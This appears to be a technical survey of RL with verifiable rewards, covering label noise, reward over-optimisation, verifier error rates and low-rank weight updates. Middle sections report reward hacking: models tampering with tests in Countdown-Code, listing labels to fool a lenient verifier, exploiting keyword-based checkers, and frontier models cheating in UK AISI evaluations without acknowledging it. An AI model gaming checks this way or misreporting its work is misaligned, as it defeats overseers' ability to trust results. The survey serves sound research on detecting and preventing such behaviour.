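Training on false labels is another way to tell learning that generalises from fitting the training data. Rahman and colleagues took 2,048 training problems and replaced some of the stored answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer in 96 attempts. Training went through the problems about 15 times. With up to 30 per cent false labels, most models did nearly as well on the tests as with correct ones. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even at 70 per cent. Llama deteriorated at 50 per cent and above, as did Qwen on the puzzles.

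In mathematics, Llama's training reward followed almost the same curve whatever the share of false labels. The model fitted false answers about as easily as true ones, whether by memorising them or by making its usual mistakes more often. A high training reward is therefore a poor sign of learning in this model.

Wang and colleagues isolated the harm done by fitting a false answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on their single algebra problem with four different stored answers:

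| Stored answer | Did the model learn to give it? | Best score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.7 (correct) | Yes | 73.4 |
| 12.8 (slightly off) | Yes | 74.8 |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gives it) | Yes | 57.0 |
| A large number the model never gives | No | 64.4 |

When the label was an answer the model never gives, the label produced no reward and so no signal, yet the score still rose well above the starting 36.0. When the model learned to answer 4, it scored 7 points lower than when it earned no reward, so a false label lowers the score when the policy can produce the labelled answer.

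### Right answers with unsupported reasoning

Rahman and colleagues point to faithfulness, meaning whether the reasoning in a response supports its final answer, to explain Llama's quick saturation. OpenAI's o3 model graded each response as aligned, partly aligned or misaligned, regardless of whether the answer was right. Llama's correct answers were aligned much less often than those of the Qwen models. A lack of variety cannot explain the saturation, since Llama's responses were more varied than the Qwen models' responses.

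This measure depends on the grader. Rahman and colleagues compared o3's grades with those of two other models and found substantial agreement, with Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) at 0.75 and 0.65. But they calculated kappa on 16 outputs from a Qwen model, and the claim here is about Llama's reasoning. They also checked a few grades by hand and report fair agreement.

Faithfulness also does not predict generalisation in every field. In science, almost all correct answers were aligned, whatever the model. On the puzzles, Llama and Qwen had comparable rates of aligned answers, although Llama saturated at step 29 and Qwen at step 150. Rahman and colleagues therefore combined the two measures by counting variety only among faithful responses. The combined measure ranked the best model first in all three fields, but this result is only suggestive because it covers so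 few models and fields.

Rahman and colleagues then tried to change the outcome by preparing the model differently before reinforcement learning. Starting from the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, they gave some models further pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train all the models on the same 43,500 problems, with either complete reasoning traces or final solutions only. Each of the four resulting models went through reinforcement learning under three kinds of weak supervision: a training set of eight problems, 70 per cent false labels, and rewards from a majority vote among the model's own answers.

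With eight problems or majority voting, only models fine-tuned on reasoning traces improved substantially on the tests. Models that had both extra pretraining and fine-tuning on traces did best in all three settings, and their reward took longer to saturate. With false labels, traces alone did not help meaningfully, while extra pretraining followed by fine-tuning on solutions led to modest gains. Traces are therefore less necessary than the paper states. Extra pretraining was not enough by itself either, since it failed in two of the three settings when fine-tuning used solutions without the reasoning.

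Fine-tuning on traces raised the faithfulness grades, as Rahman and colleagues expected. It also taught the model to write long solutions and used about four times as many tokens as the alternative. The experiment is good evidence that the preparation helps, but given these other differences, it can't show that faithfulness was the cause.

The majority-vote runs also show that training reward can rise without an answer key to memorise. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions, converged on the answer 0. In one response it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. Because every rollout gave the same answer, all of them earned full reward. Answering 0 every time would also earn full reward on new questions, so this is exploitation of the reward rather than prompt overfitting.

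### Improvement after the reward is full

Repeated training on a single problem, where memorisation should be most likely, can still improve held-out performance. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem, its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6 to 35.7. Training on 1,209 problems gave almost the same results, 73.6 and 35.9. When the only example was a geometry problem, the model approached full reward before step 100, but its average test score still rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

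Training on the geometry problem also improved performance outside mathematics. It raised accuracy on the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions, from 48.0 to 55.8 per cent, whereas training on the 1,209 problems lowered it from 48.0 to 42.2 per cent.

Some training signal remains when the reward is almost full. If the policy solves its only problem 99 per cent of the time, the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains at least one failure is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8 per cent. Each batch contained 128 copies of the problem, so about ten groups per step would still produce an update. A lone failure in a group has a large negative advantage (−2.65).

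Much of the later improvement, however, came from the entropy bonus, a term in Wang and colleagues' standard objective that rewards the model for spreading probability over more tokens. Without it, test accuracy improved little after step 150. Adding it raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling rollouts at a higher temperature added another 0.8. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, made no significant difference. This distinguishes the result from grokking, in which some small networks memorise their training data and only later generalise, because grokking depends strongly on such regularisation.

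Twenty steps of training with the entropy bonus alone, and no reward, raised the score on MATH-500 from 36.0 to 63.4 per cent and the six-benchmark average from 17.6 to 25.0. This was almost three-quarters of the MATH-500 gain from one-example training and about two-fifths of the gain in the average. Because the entropy bonus ignores correctness, it cannot teach the model which solutions are right. It probably helps the model finish its answers in the format the checker accepts. Before training, the model's response to one test problem broke down into a repeated fragment and never reached a final answer. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain from some single examples, and a similar share of the gain from the full set, to such format corrections.

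The gains that Rahman and colleagues measured in the same Qwen model call for the same caution. Part of its 29.7-point rise may come from corrected formatting, which the instruction-tuned Llama model needed less. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also gained little from any amount of data in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Its average rose from 17.5 to 19.0 with one example and to 19.8 with 1,209. Wang and colleagues reported the checkpoint from each run that scored best on the test benchmarks, so all these scores are somewhat optimistic.

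One-example training shows that training can still be useful after the reward saturates. It is weaker evidence against prompt overfitting in larger runs, because in the run on 1,209 problems, with the same model and set-up, test performance began to drop before training accuracy converged.

### Memorised benchmarks and random rewards

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Qwen2.5 models, and most of it relies on MATH-500, parts of which Qwen2.5-Math-7B can recite from memory. This recall can hide prompt overfitting. It can also be mistaken for prompt overfitting, because test accuracy levels off once the model has recalled all it can.

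Qwen2.5-Math also improves on such benchmarks when trained with random rewards, which is puzzling because the average GRPO update is then zero without clipping. Clipping treats increases and decreases in token probability differently, and Rahman and colleagues mention it as a possible source of bias in the update. A biased update can push the model towards what it already tends to write, including text it has memorised.

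*Spurious Rewards Paradox* looks for signs of such recall in Qwen2.5-Math-7B by tracking perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to the model. During 150 steps of training with incorrect rewards, the stored answers to MATH-500 became more predictable, while the complete texts became less so. In Llama and OLMo, another open model, both became less predictable. Perplexity remained high on LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark that is unlikely to be in the model's training data.

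A second test used path patching, which copies internal activations from one model into another to see which ones produce an effect. Copying activations from layers up to 20 of the trained Qwen model into the starting model restored many of the newly correct answers, while copying them from layer 21 onwards restored far fewer. Llama showed no comparable recovery. The study's interpretation is that the model retrieves a stored answer in layers 18 to 20.

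The study counts a benchmark problem as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a correction of format could produce the same change. On LiveMathBench, the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, and the study attributes those gains to format and to abilities the model already had. Some of the changes on MATH-500 presumably have the same causes.

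This makes the plateau at 72 per cent in Chen and colleagues' overtraining run harder to interpret than the fall in pass@256. The plateau could be the point where recall and format corrections stopped producing gains. Recall is unlikely to explain the fall, because it should make at least one correct answer in 256 attempts more likely. The Dafny run is useful because its divergence does not depend on a mathematics benchmark, although its weak specifications create other problems.

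### Traces of the training problems

In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between a model's responses to its RLVR training problems and its responses to similar new ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the DAPO problems for 200 steps and, at several checkpoints, sampled 32 responses to each of 300 training prompts. Responses to the same prompt became more alike in wording, logic and meaning with both GRPO and DAPO, even though DAPO's wider clip range is meant to encourage exploration.

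Responses to new prompts also converged, but less strongly. Zhang and colleagues counted the three-word sequences that expressed a step of symbolic reasoning and recurred in at least half of the responses to a prompt. Between steps 50 and 200, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 on training prompts and from 840 to 3,476 on new ones. Responses to 45 per cent of training prompts showed at most two distinct patterns of reasoning, compared with 22 per cent for new prompts. Most of the convergence therefore comes from a general change in the model, and a smaller part is specific to the problems it trained on.

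That smaller effect is enough to identify some of the problems a model was trained on from its responses alone. Zhang and colleagues sample several responses to a prompt and measure how many edits separate each response from its nearest neighbour, relative to their length. They then average the smallest of these distances. If four responses have nearest-neighbour distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, averaging the two smallest gives a score of 0.1. Using only the smallest distances matters because training usually leaves several groups of similar responses, and the groups can be far from one another. A low score suggests that the prompt was in the training data.

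Across eight trained models, the method ranked a random training prompt above a random new one 70 per cent of the time on average, with results for individual models ranging from 57 to 80 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the best earlier method, based on perplexity, reached 60. For the four publicly released models, the new prompts came from different competitions and benchmarks than the training prompts. Harder problems may lead to more varied responses whether or not a model has trained on them, so difficulty may explain part of the result for these models. For four models that the researchers trained themselves under controlled conditions, the average was 68 per cent.

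## Over-optimising an imperfect reward

Prompt overfitting can occur even when every verdict is correct. If some verdicts are wrong, a policy can also earn more reward on new problems without solving more of them. Researchers first measured this with learned reward models, where the true quality of responses rises at first and then falls while the reward keeps rising. This fall is called over-optimisation. A right-or-wrong verifier may not produce the same curve, because its reward cannot rise further once it accepts every response.

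### The law for learned reward models

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of very many responses, and human judgements are too expensive at that scale. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its preferences. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and also recorded the gold score.

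They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, while reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

where a and b are constants fitted to the data for each method.

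With a = 1 and b = 0.3, the reinforcement learning curve has slope a − b − b ln d, which reaches zero when ln d = a/b − 1 = 2.33. The gold score therefore peaks at d = 10.3, a KL divergence of 106 nats, with a gain of 3.1. The gain falls back to zero at d = 28. With the same constants in the best-of-n formula, the peak would be at d = 1.7, or 2.8 nats. The real constants differ between the methods, but Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again, so the same KL divergence can correspond to very different amounts of optimisation.

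The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They note that the reinforcement learning formula cannot hold close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy reward were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score would keep rising, half as much as the proxy reward.

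Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. A larger policy started from a higher gold score but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also describe overfitting as a special case of the same problem, in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of problems and the true objective includes all the others.

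*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. The study used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of preference data. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the expected gain cannot exceed

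$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The gain can thus grow with √K, which is d, as in the early part of the older law. Once K passes roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons, moving further cannot raise the ceiling. More data raises it slowly: with p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons adds about 40 per cent.

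Aouad and colleagues' experiments, which used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, fit this dependence on data well, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fit about as well as its square root. They tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, but did not train a policy. Their result therefore explains how high the peak can be, while the 2022 formula still describes how reinforcement learning moves past it.

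### What changes when the reward is 0 or 1

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the case of a verifier. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy makes all accepted responses more probable by the same factor, as shown earlier. If the starting policy has an acceptance rate A, the new rate is

$$\mu = \frac{A\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - A + A\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

As β shrinks, μ approaches 1 and the policy approaches the starting policy conditioned on acceptance. In the limit, rejected responses have zero probability and each accepted response is 1/A times as probable as before, so the KL divergence from the starting policy is ln(1/A). Every other policy with a reward of 1 has a larger KL divergence.

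Suppose a verifier accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, and the starting policy is right 30 per cent of the time. Of all responses, 0.3 × 0.95 = 28.5 per cent are right and accepted, and 0.7 × 0.10 = 7 per cent are wrong and accepted, so the overall acceptance rate A is 0.355. Conditioning the policy on acceptance gives a reward of 1 and a true accuracy of 0.285/0.355, or about 80 per cent. The KL divergence from the starting policy is ln(1/0.355) = 1.04 nats. With the β of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the optimal policy is indistinguishable from this conditioned policy.

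True accuracy rises in a straight line with the mean reward, μ, until the reward reaches 1. Of the accepted responses, 80 per cent are right, compared with 2.3 per cent of the rejected ones, so accuracy is 0.023 + 0.78μ. An inaccurate verifier is therefore not enough to produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found.

The figure of 80 per cent assumes that every prompt has the same mix of right and wrong answers. Conditioning happens prompt by prompt, so the result changes if the policy always solves 30 per cent of the prompts and never solves the rest. Every accepted answer to the unsolved prompts is then wrong, so true accuracy stays at 30 per cent even though reward still climbs from 0.355 to 1.

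Beyond this point, the reward is flat. In the first version of the example, a policy could give only the accepted right answers, with a KL divergence of 1.26 nats, or only the accepted wrong ones, with 2.66 nats. Both policies earn a reward of 1, but true accuracy is 100 per cent for the first and zero for the second. With a KL penalty of β = 0.04, the wrong-only policy's objective is just 0.065 lower than the conditioned policy's. Without a KL term, as in DAPO and Dr. GRPO, the two objectives are equal.

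GRPO gives no signal when the verifier accepts every rollout in a group, so any drift towards particular accepted answers must happen mostly while some rollouts still fail. Dymetman suggests that this drift occurs because a neural network may be unable to represent the conditioned policy, which would require the right proportions at every branching point of every response. Repeating a few accepted responses is much easier, and when β is small, a slightly higher acceptance rate outweighs a large loss of variety.

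Dymetman illustrates this with a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. The verifier accepts the nine sequences whose first and last symbols match, but the policy is restricted so that its last symbol can depend only on the middle one. At β = 0.2, the policy puts 97 per cent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it puts 97 per cent on 000 alone.

Dymetman stresses that the same restricted policy could come much closer to the conditioned one. But the closest version, by one measure of KL divergence, earns a reward of only 0.39, compared with 0.35 at the start. Under the restriction, raising acceptance reduces variety. The toy example exaggerates this difficulty because language models can look back at earlier tokens. The example explains a loss of variety, seen in practice as falling pass@k, but the surviving answers could be right or wrong.

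### How often verifiers err

Whether a verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones depends on what it checks. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi compiled, rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong mathematical answer, but they reject between 7 and 14 per cent of right ones on average. On general science questions, they reject 42 to 65 per cent of right answers. Most of these rejections come from notation, formatting or language. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the same set of equivalent answers.

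Unit tests tend to err by accepting incorrect programs. The original tests of MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, accept 15.3 per cent of samples that a larger set of tests rejects, although only about half of those proved wrong on inspection. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, a program searching for weaknesses found an incorrect repair that passed the tests on 28.5 per cent of the sampled tasks. Tests can also be too strict, and 61.9 per cent of those that language models wrote for software repairs wrongly rejected the reference solution.

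Language models used as verifiers usually accept too many responses. On MATH-500, one accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones. Some also accept responses with no content, in one case 80.6 per cent of the time. One exception is the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of right ones.

Nearly all these rates come from fixed sets of responses, but a verifier's error rate can change as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a strong model's. An error rate measured before training may therefore underestimate the rate at the end of training.

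### False acceptances and false rejections

A false acceptance gives the policy a wrong answer to imitate. A false rejection only withholds reward from a right one. If a policy is right with probability q, and the verifier accepts a share t of right answers and f of wrong ones, conditioning on acceptance gives a true accuracy of

$$\frac{q\,t}{q\,t + (1-q)\,f}$$

When f is zero, this equals 1 for any positive t. The table applies the formula to a policy that is right 30 per cent of the time, using the example above, the two verifiers measured on MATH-500, and an invented strict checker.

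| Verifier | Accepts of right answers | Accepts of wrong answers | Cost in nats | True accuracy at reward 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 10% | 1.04 | 80% |
| Rule-based checker | 90% | 0% | 1.31 | 100% |
| Language model | 84% | 34% | 0.72 | 52% |
| Strict checker | 50% | 0% | 1.90 | 100% |

The strict checker rejects half of all right answers, but accuracy still approaches 100% in the limit. The policy has to move further to reach it, and in practice more groups will provide no signal because they contain no accepted rollout. False rejections also lower the score reached in a fixed amount of training. In one comparison cited by Gupta and Joshi, correcting them raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

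These calculations assume that the verifier always gives the same response the same verdict. If its errors were instead random on each rollout, and it still accepted right answers 95 per cent of the time and wrong ones 10 per cent of the time, every right answer would earn 0.95 on average and every wrong one 0.10. The best policy would then give only right answers. Its average reward would be 0.95 and its true accuracy 100 per cent, compared with a reward of 1 and an accuracy of 80 per cent for the conditioned policy under fixed errors.

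This distinction helps explain a disagreement that Li and colleagues describe. One account is that RLVR tolerates false acceptances and that any exploitation comes from the starting model. The other is that training amplifies the exploitation. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the difference depends mostly on whether the policy can learn to cause the error. Random errors shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers from 1 to t − f (0.85 in the example), but right answers still earn more on average.

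There is substantial evidence that training can tolerate errors in the reward, but the tolerance depends on the model. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02 per cent on MATH-500 with the verdicts reversed on 40 per cent of the training questions, compared with 75.85 per cent without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 per cent reversed, even though right answers still received higher rewards on average.

Gupta and Joshi cite an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the policy could cause the verifier's error. The verifier accepted any response that contained a particular word. True accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent instead of 85.6 per cent with one such word, and levelled off at 64.3 per cent with another. When the word secured acceptance only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, because it offered too little advantage over solving the problem. The damage grew with that advantage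 and with how often the starting model already used the word.

Experiments with random errors disagree on whether false acceptances or false rejections do more damage. In a programming experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi, the score was 20.8 without errors, 16.0 with mostly false rejections and 14.6 with mostly false acceptances. The difference in average reward between right and wrong answers was the same in both error conditions. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on GSM8K in which false rejections did more damage. The policy's starting accuracy may explain the conflict. If a policy is right 20 per cent of the time, a 10 per cent rate of false acceptance corrupts 8 per cent of all verdicts, while the same rate of false rejection corrupts 2 per cent. For a policy that is right 80 per cent of the time, these figures swap.

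### Experiments that measure both rewards

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives the cleanest evidence that a verifier's errors cause exploitation. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model descriptions of trains, each labelled as going east or west, and asked for a general rule that explains the labels. They trained the model twice, changing only the verifier. The lenient verifier checked only whether the answer gave the listed trains the right labels. The strict one first renamed the trains, so an answer that relied on the names of individual trains failed.

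Under the lenient verifier, the lenient and strict scores rose together until about step 250. The lenient score then kept climbing while the strict one levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The model had learned to list labels instead of finding rules. This is exploitation without over-optimisation, because the true score stopped rising but did not fall. Under the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

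Helff and colleagues also tested finished models on 1,000 such tasks. GPT-5 gave 4 answers that passed only the lenient check, and GPT-5 nano gave 368. Models that the researchers classed as trained without RLVR gave none. However, two of the three Olmo models trained with RLVR also gave none, and OpenAI's models are only presumed to have been trained with it. Two 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo allow a closer comparison. Olmo 3 gave no such answers, while Olmo 3.1, after longer RLVR, gave 13.

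Lenient tests do not always have this effect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), held-out accuracy changed by only 0.20 points even though the training reward was inflated. This fits the conditioning result.

Arunkumar and colleagues compared several kinds of error on one task. They could compute the true reward of every explanation exactly, because their access rules cover a finite set of 124,416 situations. Training on the exact reward raised the true score from 0.731 to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in the other. Training on the verifier that ignored superfluous reasons lowered the true score, as described earlier. So did training on a differently built verifier that also ignored them, which ended with a verifier score of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692.

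Other faulty verifiers did little harm. One used an outdated set of rules, and training still produced true scores of 0.875 and 0.840. Its scores were often wrong, but it usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO depends on comparisons within a group. Another verifier checked only the final decision. The model satisfied it almost at once, so 137 of 150 steps gave no signal, and the true score ended at 0.714, within the margin of error of where it had started. In a repeat on other software, a run with this verifier ended with a true score 0.094 below that of the run trained on the exact reward, while the verifier's score was still almost perfect.

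From these runs, Arunkumar and colleagues derived a rule that the loss in true score is proportional to how often the verifier ranks the worse of two explanations higher, multiplied by the share of steps that give a signal. By this measure, verifiers that scored explanations too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low. This supports the view that false acceptances are more dangerous than false rejections, although most of these rewards were graded rather than 0 or 1.

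The verifier that ignored superfluous reasons caused a loss in all ten replication runs, and the loss exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. The losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, smaller than the 0.218 in the original experiment, and the researchers could not explain the difference. One model showed no clear loss until they gave it more preparatory training, which suggests that a policy needs some competence before it can exploit a verifier.

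In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) report over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' sense. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with a language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. They then compared this verifier's judgements with those of a panel of three stronger models. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited 10.3 per cent of all criteria in medicine and 19.8 per cent in science. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly credited 4.8 per cent in medicine and 5.5 per cent in science.

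Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

This share can rise without exploitation. A verifier with random errors will sometimes credit a criterion that it rejected 25 steps earlier, even if the answer is no better. As real improvements become rarer, such errors make up more of the new credits. The reward curves are stronger evidence of exploitation, because the weak verifier's score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while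 the policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

In medicine, policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same increase in wrong credits. Policy size also made little difference in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes: they credited criteria that an answer only partly met, treated unstated points as stated, and accepted answers that were merely on the right topic.

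A better verifier did not correct faults in the criteria. Judges who used the criteria preferred the model trained with the strong verifier, while judges without them preferred the starting model. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues thus found that verifiers can misapply the criteria and that, separately, the criteria can fail to capture what makes an answer good.

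### Why some exploits take over

Reinforcement learning can strengthen an exploit only if the policy sometimes produces it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this with arithmetic puzzles that the model answers by editing a small program. The model can earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the test or the problem statement. A separate check of the arithmetic shows whether it actually solved the puzzle. Under reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to tamper, and the other six improved at the puzzles.

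Before reinforcement learning, the researchers then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2 per cent of these solutions, fewer than 200, involved tampering. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not learned to tamper before, now tampered in 80 to 90 per cent of rollouts at the peak. Llama-3.1-8B still almost never did. With the dataset fixed at 2,000 examples, raising the share that involved tampering from 5 to 20 per cent made the behaviour start earlier in all three small models tested.

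So few examples can matter because GRPO samples and scores responses in groups. If a policy tampers in 1 per cent of its responses, a group of eight rollouts includes at least one such response about 8 per cent of the time. At a tampering rate of one in 10,000, this falls to 0.08 per cent. If the policy cannot solve a puzzle and one of the eight rollouts contains a tampered solution, that rollout is the only one accepted and receives an advantage of +2.65.

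Conditioning on acceptance would not produce such high tampering rates on puzzles the model can solve. If a policy solves a puzzle honestly 10 per cent of the time and tampers 1 per cent of the time, tampering makes up 1/11 of accepted answers, or about 9 per cent. But Khalifa and colleagues observed that some models stopped producing correct solutions they had produced before. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a model trained on the same task with only the imperfect reward also quickly learned to exploit that reward.

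One likely reason is that a policy can choose a strategy but cannot know beforehand whether an honest attempt will succeed. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) analyses this choice. In one of its tasks, a model judges whether a program is correct. If it reports a bug, it must supply an example of the failure, and it receives a reward of r if the example works. If it says the program is correct, it receives a reward of b without any check. On a faulty program, the model always receives b for calling the program correct, while it receives r with probability p for reporting the bug. Training should favour honesty when pr/b exceeds 1.

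None of their runs above this threshold ended in collapse, across seven combinations of model and task. Below it, some models recovered because training raised p in time. With pr/b at 0.95, honesty in four runs fell and then returned to between 68 and 85 per cent. Four control runs all collapsed when the honest answer was rewarded at random with the same initial probability, so that getting better at it brought no extra reward.

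With a plain reward of 0 or 1, r and b are equal, so the ratio pr/b is p. An exploit that always works then has the advantage over any honest method that sometimes fails. We might therefore expect more exploitation on harder problems, and Helff and colleagues found this. Their models gave 40 answers that passed only the lenient check in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. Rewarding honest answers more also has a limit. When Bottman and Oblomkov set pr/b to 3, their two programming models recognised only 45 and 52 per cent of correct programs as correct.

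### Cheating by current models

Finished models also take forbidden shortcuts. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates from security tests with 475 runs per model: 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 12.6 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 9.1 for Claude 4.7 Opus. The differences between the three GPT models are small enough to be due to chance.

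According to The Next Web, AISI counts an action as cheating if it reaches the goal by a shortcut outside the task's scope or one the rules explicitly ban. CyberScoop reports that the models generally did not acknowledge that they were cheating, and that fewer than half said it was wrong when a user challenged them.

CyberScoop reports that AISI's researchers found no relation between cheating and capability, and that they suspect training methods explain the cheating. But the models differ in data, rewards and safety training, so comparing their cheating rates cannot isolate the effect of faulty verifiers. Isolating that effect would require pairs of runs that differ only in the verifier, like those of Helff and colleagues.

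## What it means for a weight update to be low-rank

The claim that implicit reward overfitting occurs is about parts of a weight update, so testing it requires a way to divide the update. The usual way is singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components ordered by size. Papers use "low-rank" in at least five senses, and evidence that an update is low-rank in one sense is often not evidence that it is low-rank in another.

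### Singular value decomposition

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, each of which turns a vector of inputs into a vector of outputs. The weight update ΔW of one matrix is the trained matrix minus the starting one. Singular value decomposition writes it as a sum:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots + \sigma_r u_r v_r^{\top}$$

The input directions v have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the output directions u. Each term takes the amount of the input that lies along its v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and adds the result to the output along its u. The singular values are positive and ordered from largest to smallest. The number of singular values, r, is the rank of the update, and the term with the largest, σ₁, is the rank-1 component.

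The update diag(3, 1) has 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its singular values are 3 and 1. The squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values, here 9 + 1 = 10. The leading component, diag(3, 0), accounts for 9 of that 10, or 90 per cent. No other rank-1 matrix is closer to the full update.

Effective rank turns all the singular values into one number. A common version divides each value by their sum to get proportions p, then takes the exponential of their entropy:

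$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_r}$$

For diag(3, 1), the proportions are 0.75 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.56, and the effective rank is about 1.75. Two equal singular values would give an effective rank of 2. Squaring the singular values first would give 1.38 for the same matrix, so effective ranks are comparable only if they come from the same formula.

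Papers also define the leading share, the portion of an update attributed to its largest singular value σ₁, in different ways. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) divides σ₁² by the squared Frobenius norm. *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) divides σ₁ by the sum of the singular values. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) divides σ₁ by the Frobenius norm, without squaring either. For diag(3, 1), these measures give 90, 75 and 95 per cent. They can differ much more in a large matrix. If one singular value is 10 and 999 others are 1, they give 9.1, 1.0 and 30 per cent.

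### Five claims that papers call low rank

A paper that describes RLVR updates as low-rank may be making any of these claims:

1. Few singular values of the update differ from zero.
2. The largest singular value accounts for a large share of the norm.
3. The rank-1 component alone reproduces the trained model's performance.
4. The checkpoints of a run lie along one trajectory direction.
5. Training a small adapter works as well as training all the weights.

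Four updates to a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights show how the simplest measurements differ:

| Update | Rank | Leading share of squared norm | Effective rank | Entries that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry is 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| Identity matrix (1s on the diagonal) | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Independent random entries | 1,000 | 0.4% | About 805 | 100% |
| One singular value of 10, 999 of 1 | 1,000 | 9.1% | 986 | Depends on the directions |

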